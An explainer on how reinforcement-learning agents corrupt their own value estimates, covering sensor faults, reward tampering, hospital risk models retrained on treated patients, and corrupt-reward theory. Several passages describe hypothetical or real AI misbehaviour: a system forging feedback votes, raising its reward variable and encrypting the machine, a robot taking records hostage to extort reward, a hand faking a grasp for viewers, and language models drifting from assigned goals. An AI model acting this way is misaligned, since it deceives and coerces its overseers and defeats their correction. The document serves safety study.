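# How an Agent's Own Interventions Can Corrupt Its Estimates of Long-Run Value

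## How an agent's own actions can distort its estimate of long-run value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many agents estimate how good each situation is in the long run and use these estimates to choose their actions. They base the estimates on what they did, what happened next and how much reward they received.

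Most actions do not affect how an agent estimates long-run value, but some do. An agent may be able to alter the instrument that measures its reward, edit its own program, or sway the people who grade it. An intervention is any action, whatever its purpose, that changes what the agent's later value estimates are based on. An intervention can be the best available action by the agent's current estimate and still make the next estimate wrong. Value corruption here means a lasting gap between estimated and true long-run value that the agent's own action caused and that then guides its choices. True value is defined by the intended reward, which is what the designers want to score, while the observed reward is the number the agent actually receives.

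### Rewards, values and updates

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action using its policy (the rule that maps states to actions), receives a reward and moves to the next state.

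The action that pays most now may cost more later. A robot that collects empty cans in an office earns more by searching than by waiting for people to bring it cans, but searching on a low battery may strand it, and a rescue costs more than a can is worth. So the agent has to score whole futures, and the standard score is the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half of its undiscounted value. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. For example, a steady reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 10r at γ = 0.9. The value function V gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onwards under a given policy.

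An agent that does not know the transition rule cannot calculate V and has to learn it. It could wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards and correct its estimates then. Temporal-difference learning starts earlier. It relies on an identity: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. After every step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward that sum:

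V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate temporal-difference learning with a drive home in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their standard textbook. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes in slow highway traffic, the driver expects another 25, for a total of 50. A temporal-difference learner immediately moves its first estimate from 30 toward 50 because it treats the later estimate as better, while a learner that waits for final outcomes would keep the first estimate at 30 until the car reached home.

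Usually the later estimate is better, since more of the trip lies behind it, but the update rule uses it even when it is worse. Suppose something keeps the driver's estimate at the highway exit ten minutes too long. Over the next trips, the estimate for the stretch before the exit gradually takes on the same error, then the estimate for the stretch before that, and so on back to the office. With discounting, the error is multiplied by γ at each step back. If γ is 0.9, an error of 10 in one state becomes 9 in the state before it and 8.1 in the one before that.

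Temporal-difference learning can correct a bad initial guess. For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, it converges to the correct values with probability 1, provided that every state keeps coming up and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. But these values are correct only for the rewards the agent receives, so if those rewards are wrong, the method converges just as reliably to the wrong values.

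### A robot and its sensor

Suppose a cleaning robot has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. A sensor measures the dirt the robot picks up. Cleaning gives a reward of 1 per step, so the value of continuing to clean is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Idling gives no reward, and the robot correctly estimates its value as 0.

Then the sensor develops a fault and registers only half of the dirt. Cleaning now earns an observed reward of 0.5 a step, so its estimated value falls to 5. The robot can recalibrate the sensor, which takes one step and earns nothing, after which its estimate for cleaning returns to 10. Recalibrating is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for continuing to clean with the faulty sensor. A human technician would also recalibrate. The choice is locally justified, meaning that it is the best one by the agent's estimate when it chooses.

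The repair works, with one side effect. Whenever the robot stands still, the sensor now mistakes the hum of its motor for dirt and reads 2 a step. The true reward for idling is still 0. Like most learning agents, the robot occasionally tries something other than its preferred action, in this case a short spell of standing still. Each idle step that leads to another idle step produces the update

V ← V + 0.5[2 + 0.9V − V] = 0.95V + 1

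The estimate for idling starts at 0 and rises to 1, then 1.95, then 2.85. After n updates it is 20(1 − 0.95ⁿ). It reaches 9.73 after the thirteenth update and 10.25 after the fourteenth, which is more than cleaning is worth. From then on the robot does no work, and the estimate keeps rising toward 20.

When the estimate reaches 20, the temporal-difference error is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0, so the learning rule stops changing it. The estimate now predicts the observed reward exactly, and further experience will only confirm it, even though the true long-run value of idling has been 0 throughout.

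The learning rate affects only when the crossing happens. At a rate of 0.1, it comes at the 69th update instead of the 14th, and the estimate still ends at 20. The discount factor determines the size of the error, because a constant misreading of e per step becomes an error of e/(1 − γ) in long-run value, which is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 100e at γ = 0.99. If idling had read 0.8 per step, the estimate would have settled at 8, and the robot would have kept cleaning because the error was too small to change its actions.

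The estimate also depends on the update rule. Q-learning, a widely used relative of the rule above, values an action by assuming the agent will then follow the best course it knows. One idle step followed by a return to cleaning is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the start, so under Q-learning the estimate for idling passes 10 at the fourth update.

The error also spreads to other locations. Suppose the false reading occurs only at the charging dock. Once the dock's estimate reaches 20, a spot k unrewarded steps away has an estimated value of 20 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 10.6 at six steps and 9.6 at seven. A robot cleaning anywhere within six steps of the dock would stop cleaning and drive there.

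Better foresight alone would not have solved the problem. A robot that predicted the side effect but still maximised observed reward would have valued recalibration followed by idling at 0.9 × 20 = 18, twice the figure that originally made the repair look sensible.

The example is a toy, but researchers have built similar faults into simulated bodies. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave a simulated four-legged walker a spurious bonus whenever high contact force coincided with forward speed, to imitate a motion sensor that saturates. Their measure of intended performance excludes the bonus.

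### Four things an intervention can change

The sensor is one of several places where an agent can disturb its own learning. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) proposed a systematic way to look for the others. They draw the agent and its surroundings as a causal graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever it influences, then ask whether each item can mislead the agent and whether the agent's actions can change it. The items in their graphs fall into four groups: the data, the reward signal, the agent's own goals or decision rule, and the people who give feedback. Most of their examples are hypothetical, and they chose them to be plausible for more advanced systems.

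An agent's actions can corrupt the data it learns from, and the rest of its value estimate depends on those data. Many agents store their experience as records of state, action, reward and next state, and retrain on these records repeatedly, so a bad batch does damage more than once. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, an AI system runs a city and learns the residents' preferences from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it votes in favour of everything it does, including submitting false votes. In a milder case that involves no forgery, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question, and the predictable answer goes into the training data as though it were a free preference.

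Missing data can also mislead an agent, since it learns little about what it never tries. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) presents a general model of an agent that acts on its beliefs about cause and effect and revises them in light of what follows. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so they have never made the observation that could refute their belief. The paper calls this a steady state, in which the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces feedback that those beliefs can explain. In a contrasting example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. Locals breed snakes for the money, some escape, and the number of cobras rises. The governor's beliefs cannot explain the increase, so he learns. The tribe's error is not quite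 value corruption as defined above, because the ritual did not create the false belief but only prevents the tribe from correcting it.

An agent might corrupt its reward signal, the function that calculates it, or the inputs to that function. In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, an automated system administrator notices that one variable in the computer's memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it again. Replacing the reward function can do more lasting damage, because it may affect every later reward, while tampering with the signal affects the reward at that step. An agent could also corrupt the inputs, as when a surveillance system rewarded for low crime blacks out its cameras. The cleaning robot also corrupted its input, though by accident. Theorists describe such cases with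 the corrupt-reward model, a Markov decision process in which the observed reward can differ from the intended one. For agents that can rewrite their reward function, the best-known remedy is current-reward optimisation, in which the agent judges all future outcomes by its current reward function.

An agent's actions may also change the agent itself. Textbook models place the agent outside its environment, but a real agent is a program on a computer that its actions may affect. Everitt and Hutter represent this by letting the agent's action at one step influence its policy at the next. An agent that improves its own code might subtly and unintentionally damage its reward function. They argue that such failures are often much worse than a broken sensor or motor. Most accidents leave the original goal about as well served as if the agent had never existed, whereas an agent that competently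 pursues a corrupted goal is likely to do the original one real harm. The argument depends on the agent's competence and reach. If a cleaning robot idles, little is lost beyond the cleaning it would have done.

In many systems, people supply the reward, either directly or through the data that train a reward function, and an agent can also act on those people. It might change what they see. In one real case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself so that it looked to a human viewer as if it were holding the object. The agent might also pressure people, like the household robot Everitt and Hutter describe, which is rewarded by remote control and takes its owner's vinyl records hostage, breaking one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward. Or it might change the people themselves, with a drug or a false memory that makes them approve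 of anything. Some writers use "value corruption" only for this kind of change in human values, which differs from the use here.

### Value corruption and neighbouring terms

The nearest neighbour is reward hacking, which means gaining observed reward while doing worse by the intended reward, by any route. Opryshko and colleagues give a precise test for a single change of policy. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted sum of observed reward under policy π, and J_R*(π) for the same sum of intended reward. A change from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

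J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π)

When the cleaning robot switches from cleaning to idling, its observed return rises from 10 to 20 and its intended return falls from 10 to 0, so the switch meets the test. Under a strict reading, the repair that led to the switch also meets the test. Recalibrating and then cleaning raised the observed return from 5 to 9 but lowered the intended return from 10 to 9, because the robot gave up one step of cleaning. The repair therefore reduced the intended return by 1, compared with 10 for the switch to idling.

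Reward hacking can happen without value corruption. An agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* found that it scored more by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race. The designers had chosen a score that the agent could raise without winning. The agent exploited this existing flaw but did not change how the game awarded points.

An agent's actions can also make it underestimate long-run value. A robot might mop a storeroom and immediately try working there, unable to sense that the floor is wet. Its wheels slip and it earns 0, which is an accurate reward for that visit. If the floor had been dry, the room would have yielded 1.5 per step, for a long-run value of 15, compared with 10 elsewhere. If the bad visit lowers the robot's estimate so much that it never returns, it loses 5 in long-run value because of its own mopping. Yet observed and intended reward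 matched at every step, so no change of policy could have raised one and lowered the other. More exploration would correct this robot's estimate, whereas the cleaning robot came across its false reading by exploring.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent's true value to its designers is at least the value it achieves by its own measure, minus its misalignment. Misalignment is the expected size of the difference between the two measures over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. Leaving aside a rescaling that they apply to both measures, the idle robot scores 20 by its own measure and has a misalignment of 20, so the bound is 0, which is exactly what its idling is worth. While the robot was still cleaning with the repaired sensor, its misalignment was zero. The sensor was just as wrong about idling then, but this caused no loss until the policy moved toward idling.

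Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking because it covers only cases in which the agent influences the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explicitly excludes gaming a badly chosen reward function. The *CoastRunners* boat therefore hacked its reward without tampering with it, while the cleaning robot did both. The robot had no plan to tamper, but the paper's causal definition does not require one. Under that definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. The paper adds that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them. Tampering does not always lead to value corruption. If engineers notice a false reading after one step, undo it and delete the record, no lasting gap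 remains.

Goal drift is a change in behaviour in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in language models that managed a simulated stock portfolio, by counting how much money went into shares that suited the assigned goal. They made no claim about the models' internal states, and their measure doesn't require a value estimate. Drift may also start with another agent's actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the models took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Because the weaker model's actions, not their own, had misled them, this is goal drift without value corruption as defined here.

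The remaining kind of error is ordinary estimation error, which every learner has. An estimate based on three visits to a state will be off by chance, and thirty more visits will normally bring it closer. A useful test for any wrong estimate is therefore whether more of the data the agent now collects would shrink the error. More data widened the cleaning robot's gap from 1 after the first update to nearly 20, while the robot that avoids the storeroom collects no more data about it.

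The subject has no settled name, and its results are spread across several literatures. Everitt and colleagues list reward hacking, reward corruption, specification gaming and wireheading as related or overlapping labels, and note an overlap with corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction. Halpern and colleagues place their work within economic research on agents who persistently hold a wrong model of the world, where a recurring finding is that agents' beliefs do not converge on the truth. Even a single remedy, current-reward optimisation, has several names. It is called "simulation optimization" in Everitt and Hutter, "current-RF optimization" in Everitt and colleagues three years later, and "current utility optimization" in Opryshko and colleagues.

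## Hospital risk models retrained on the patients they helped

The cleaning robot went wrong because its sensor gave false readings, but a hospital's risk model can go just as wrong with accurate records, no tampering and effective treatment. The model estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome from facts like age and blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients it flags, and more of them survive. When the hospital later retrains the model on their records, the new model rates similar patients as low-risk.

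The agent here consists of the model, the doctors and their rule for acting on the model's output. Its value estimate is the predicted risk. Treatment changes the data, one of the four things an intervention can change.

### A treatment that erases the case for itself

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 similar patients a year, and treatment cuts their death rate from 30% to 10%. The hospital trained its first model on records from before the treatment existed, so the model predicts a 30% risk of death for each patient. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. They therefore treat all 1,000 patients, and 100 die instead of 300.

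At the end of the year the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, which show 100 deaths among 1,000 patients. The new prediction is 10%, which is below the threshold, so treatment stops and 300 patients die the following year. The next retraining brings the prediction back to 30%, and treatment resumes. Deaths average 200 a year, twice as many as if the hospital had kept the first model.

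As a statistic, the 10% is correct. The retrained model estimates

P(death | patient's features, current treatment policy)

while the decision rule takes the number to be

P(death | patient's features, no treatment)

If doctors treat a share p of these patients, the first quantity is 0.3 − 0.2p and the second is 0.3. The error is 0.2p, the effect of the treatment multiplied by the share of patients who get it. The error grows when the drug works better or when doctors follow more of the alerts. In this hospital, treatment continues after retraining only if doctors ignore more than half of the alerts. At p = 0.4, the new prediction is 22%, just high enough for treatment to continue, and 220 patients die every year.

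More records of treated patients would not help, since ten thousand of them would only settle the estimate more firmly at 10%. This is not reward hacking either, because stopping treatment raises both the actual deaths and the deaths the hospital counts. Whether it is value corruption depends on whether the gap lasts. Here a year without treatment closes the gap but causes 200 more deaths, and the next year of treatment reopens it.

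The gap can become permanent when doctors adjust the treatment to the score instead of switching it on and off. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% fully treated. Suppose doctors give full treatment at a score of 60% and proportionally less at lower scores. The first score, 50%, leads to five-sixths of full treatment, which lowers the actual risk to about 17%. Repeated retraining on the outcomes then gives scores of 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, eventually settling at 30%. At that point the patient gets half of the full treatment and has a 30% risk, so the score looks accurate, even though acting on the original 50% would have kept the risk at 17%.

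Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed both patterns in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They write each new score as a function h of the last one. Because a higher score leads to more treatment and so a lower risk, h slopes downward and has exactly one fixed point, where retraining leaves the score unchanged. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, repeated retraining eventually makes the score alternate between two values, unless it starts at the fixed point. If interventions change only mildly with the score, and risk changes only mildly with the interventions, the score converges. The slope in the example above is −2/3. If full treatment began at a score of 30% instead of 60%, the slope would be −4/3, and the score would end up alternating between 10% and about 37%.

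Liley and colleagues also prove that a hospital can get worse performance after switching to a better fitting method. An accurate score leads to effective treatment, which makes the next training set less like the untreated population. They illustrate this with influenza. Widespread vaccination makes the disease rare, so someone reading the new figures naively could conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

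### Evidence from hospital data

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) gave the problem its usual name. They argued that the more a model and its accompanying treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to degrade. Refitting is the standard response to a degrading model, but in this case it may be the wrong one.

A model can contain the error before anyone retrains it, if its first training set already includes treated patients. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) collects real examples. In the 1990s, researchers built a model of death from pneumonia to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They probably did well because hospitals had given them intensive care, so sending them home would have removed the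 reason for their low risk. British doctors use another model, QRISK3, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored that some people in the data started taking statins during the follow-up period, so a low score may partly reflect the effect of the statins.

The largest test of retraining itself is a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They took 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston and simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions, varying how often the doctors complied and how well the treatment worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records, held its sensitivity (the share of deaths it flags in advance) at 90%, and measured its specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged). After one retraining, a model predicting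 death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.

Using one model could also make another less accurate. When the hospital first used a model for acute kidney injury and then built one for mortality, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These ranges are wide because the results depend on the assumed compliance and effectiveness, which a real hospital rarely knows in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked everywhere, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when doctors used a model.

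A hospital that never retrains its model may still misjudge it. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model based on health records and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged, some of whom then avoided the bad outcome. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and effective, though the model had not changed. In a further simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the share of alerts that proved correct by about 65%. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or scrap a model that was helping patients.

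It is harder to tell why a model's accuracy dropped in a live hospital than in a simulation. *Validation is not enough* (2026) points out that a clinical AI system becomes bound up with changing workflows, record-keeping and care pathways. Any of these, rather than successful treatment, might have caused the drop.

### When the prediction makes itself true

In the examples so far, good treatment made a correct prediction look wrong. Withholding treatment from patients with a poor outlook can make a wrong prediction look correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure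 after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will never show it, because none of them receive it. This error therefore doesn't correct itself, unlike the one in the 20% threshold example.

Standard accuracy checks can make such a policy look successful. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the patients who benefit less.

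Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. An auditor would see the AUC rise from 0.65 when the centre treated everyone to 0.75 under the new policy, although 20 more people die within six months. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

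They prove a sharper result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every type of patient, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment made no difference. A model that stays perfectly calibrated after deployment was therefore useless for deciding treatment. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so they don't cover ordinary mixed practice. They do show that good accuracy after deployment isn't enough to establish that a model is safe.

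### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply the general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction on a case Z), and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ. A model is performatively stable if

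θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In words, no other model fits the data produced by its use better than it does, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model satisfies a different condition:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here each candidate model changes the data, so the optimal model is the one with the lowest loss on the data that results from its use. Retraining searches for a stable model rather than this optimal one.

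Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data shift per unit change in the model's parameters θ, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β bounds how fast the slope of the loss can change. Without such a limit, there may be no stable point. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The hospital with the 20% threshold has the same structure, because a prediction above 20% produces 10% mortality and any other prediction produces 30%.

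A stable model can be poor even at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. The guarantee fails outside those conditions, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. A predictor can also be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about and still have the greatest possible loss, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

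A more basic problem for patients is that the loss measures accuracy, not survival. Suppose 40% of the transplant patients would survive on the machine and none without it. If a model predicts 0% survival, the patients are kept off the machine and all die, so its squared error is zero. Any prediction high enough to get them treated has an expected squared error of at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because nobody can tell which 40% will live. The prediction of 0% is therefore stable and optimal under this loss, even though 40 of every 100 patients die who would have lived with treatment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns that a deployed model that maximises accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care.

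### Recovering the untreated risk

In the 1,000-patient example, the hospital needs to know what would happen without treatment, but its new records contain no such cases. Adding treatment as an input to the model can produce misleading estimates of the treatment's effect. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease, includes blood-pressure medication as an input. For one 75-year-old smoker described by van Geloven and colleagues, it gives a five-year risk of 15% on the medication and 11% off it. The difference probably arises because people on the medication were already in worse health, in ways the model does not record, so these figures don't show that she should stop taking it.

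Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", which estimates a separate risk for each treatment option. For the 1,000 patients, the model would report a risk of 30% without treatment and 10% with it. Estimating both numbers from ordinary records requires a causal model of why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. Ansari and colleagues apply the same idea to monitoring by estimating how much the model changed the death rate through treatment, then subtracting that change from the observed rate. In the worked example the change is −20 points, so the corrected rate is 10 − (−20) = 30%.

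Reweighting by treatment probability is one way to make such estimates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients are severe cases, with an untreated mortality of 50%, and the other 500 are mild cases, with an untreated mortality of 10%. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. That leaves 100 severe patients untreated, of whom 50 die, and 400 mild ones, of whom 40 die. Mortality among the untreated is 90 in 500, or 18%, and a model trained only on these patients would stop treatment for everyone.

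Reweighting counts each untreated patient in inverse proportion to their chance of being untreated. A severe case counts five times and a mild one 1.25 times, which gives 250 + 50 = 300 deaths per 1,000, the correct 30%. But if the records do not show severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate is 18% again. If doctors treat every severe case, there are no untreated severe patients to reweight. Ansari and colleagues note that no test can confirm that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

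Randomised withholding avoids that assumption. The hospital chooses some patients at random and calculates no score for them, so their doctors treat them as they would have without the model. The hospital then retrains the model only on this group, called a holdout set. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't substitute for the holdout set, as the 18% figure shows.

A smaller holdout set leaves fewer patients untreated but raises the chance of stopping treatment by mistake. In the original example, patients without a score get no treatment, so holding out 100 of the 1,000 causes about 20 extra deaths a year. Holding out 30 causes only 6, but with so few patients, the observed mortality would be at or below 20% by chance in about one update in six. Treatment would then stop for the other 970 patients, causing about 194 extra deaths, or about 31 a year on average. With 100 held out,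 the chance of this mistake is about one in sixty, and it adds an average of 3 deaths a year. In total, holding out 30 patients leads to about 37 extra deaths a year and holding out 100 leads to about 23, compared with an average of 100 under naive retraining.

Never updating the model would be better still in this example, because nothing else changes, but real populations and treatments do change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that when risk drifts over time and a score is useful only to the extent that it is accurate, the excess cost of a well-chosen holdout scheme grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With naive retraining or no updating, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. If the population is a thousand times larger, the excess cost therefore rises by a factor of at most about a hundred with the holdout scheme, and at least about a thousand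 with either alternative.

The ethical objection is that patients in a holdout set bear a risk for the benefit of later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, the error spreads to everyone. They discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would still get standard care, but doctors would allocate aspirin less accurately, and more of these women would develop the condition. Ansari and colleagues think the objection grows stronger once a model becomes part of standard care, since withholding it may then put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care.

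Randomising wards or doctors instead of individual patients raises a similar problem, though van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to show that deploying a model is safe. Balcarcel and colleagues object that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Withholding a score is easiest to justify when the outcome is mild and doctors manage well without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest tooth decay as an example, and concede that their cost argument does not apply where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

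## Agents that can reach states where the reward signal is wrong

The hospital at least had a correct count of its deaths, but an agent with a faulty reward signal has no figure as reliable to work from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what such an agent can still learn. One of its examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there.

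### The corrupt-reward model

The model is a Markov decision process with one addition. Every state s has an intended reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s leaves the intended reward unchanged in the kitchen but always returns 1 in the shower, whatever the intended reward is. The robot sees only the output of C_s, which is R̂.

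The corruption function never changes. Walking to a place where the sensor fails counts as an intervention because the rewards the robot collects there go into its later value estimates. The model can also represent lasting tampering if the state includes the sensor's condition, so that "in the kitchen with a rewired sensor" and "in the kitchen with a working sensor" are different states.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is the total intended reward that the best policy would have earned with full knowledge of the world, minus the total that the agent earned. They add up rewards without discounting. The worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds the agent might be in.

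### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the designers assume nothing about how the robot's reward sensor can fail. The sensor reads 1 when the robot showers and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the cake reading is correct but showering is actually worth 0.

Now build a mirror world. Replace every intended reward x with 1 − x, and change the corruption function so that it undoes the flip:

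C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

In the mirror world, showering is really worth 1 and baking 0.2, but the readings are still 1 and 0.8. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it showers for 100 steps, it loses 80 in the first world and nothing in the mirror world. The reverse is true if it bakes. If it splits its time equally, it loses 40 in each.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let G be the intended reward that a policy earns over t steps in the first world, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn there. The flip turns every intended reward x into 1 − x, so in the mirror world the policy earns t − G and the best policy earns t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m whatever G is, so at least one of them is at least (M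 − m)/2. For the pair of worlds in which M − m is largest, M − m is the greatest regret that any policy can suffer, so no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of that maximum.

The theorem allows every possible corruption function, which leaves no connection between readings and intended rewards. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, but it still shows that any useful assumption about the corruption has to come from outside the agent's own rewards.

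A similar argument works when the corruption is much more limited. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two worlds, each with a single state and a single action, in which an adversary replaces each reward with probability ε. The observed rewards have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, but the long-run values differ by at least 0.5σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If the adversary corrupts 1% of rewards and σ is 1, the difference is at least 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and at least 5 at γ = 0.99. Any estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference in one of the two worlds, however many rewards the agent collects.

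### Why knowing that corruption is rare may not help

Designers usually know something about where a sensor can fail. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay in any state, and that good states are common. At least half of the risky states have an intended reward of ½ or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on for other thresholds.

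Everitt and colleagues then consider two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each world they might be in and update these probabilities as they observe more. One maximises expected observed reward, so it goes to the shower. The other maximises expected intended reward and treats each reading only as evidence. It has no incentive to fool its sensor, and its starting probabilities reflect the fact that corruption is limited. They prove that both agents can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

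An agent might visit six risky states with reward readings of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, then settle on the state it thinks best, presumably the sixth. If every reading is accurate, this is the right choice. But the sensor could have swapped the readings of the first and sixth states, so that the sixth is really worth 1/6 and the first is worth 1. This case still satisfies every assumption, because only two states are corrupt and good states are as common as before. The agent would see the same readings and make the same choice, losing 5/6 at every step, or 0.99 if there were 100 states.

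More visits would not help. The corruption is a fixed function of the state, so the agent observes a reward of 1 every time it visits the sixth state. The agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, but it cannot identify them from anything it can observe.

These are worst-case results. If an agent's starting probabilities are right, no other policy does better on average, and a world in which the best-looking state is actually the worst may be very improbable. But an agent that searches for the highest reading will find the shower because the fault makes the reading there high, so it does not encounter corrupt states at random.

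### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it has no other reading to check the false one against. Everitt and colleagues propose an alternative, decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent in each state gets a reading of the reward for a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen how good it is for a robot to stand in the shower.

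Suppose that at most one location is corrupt. In the shower, the sensor reports that showering is worth 1, but in the kitchen and the hallway the robot learns that it is worth 0. The two matching readings can't both be wrong, so showering is worth 0. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the intended reward of every state if it can observe each reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q readings are wrong, so the correct readings, which all agree, form a majority. Once the agent has learned these rewards, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

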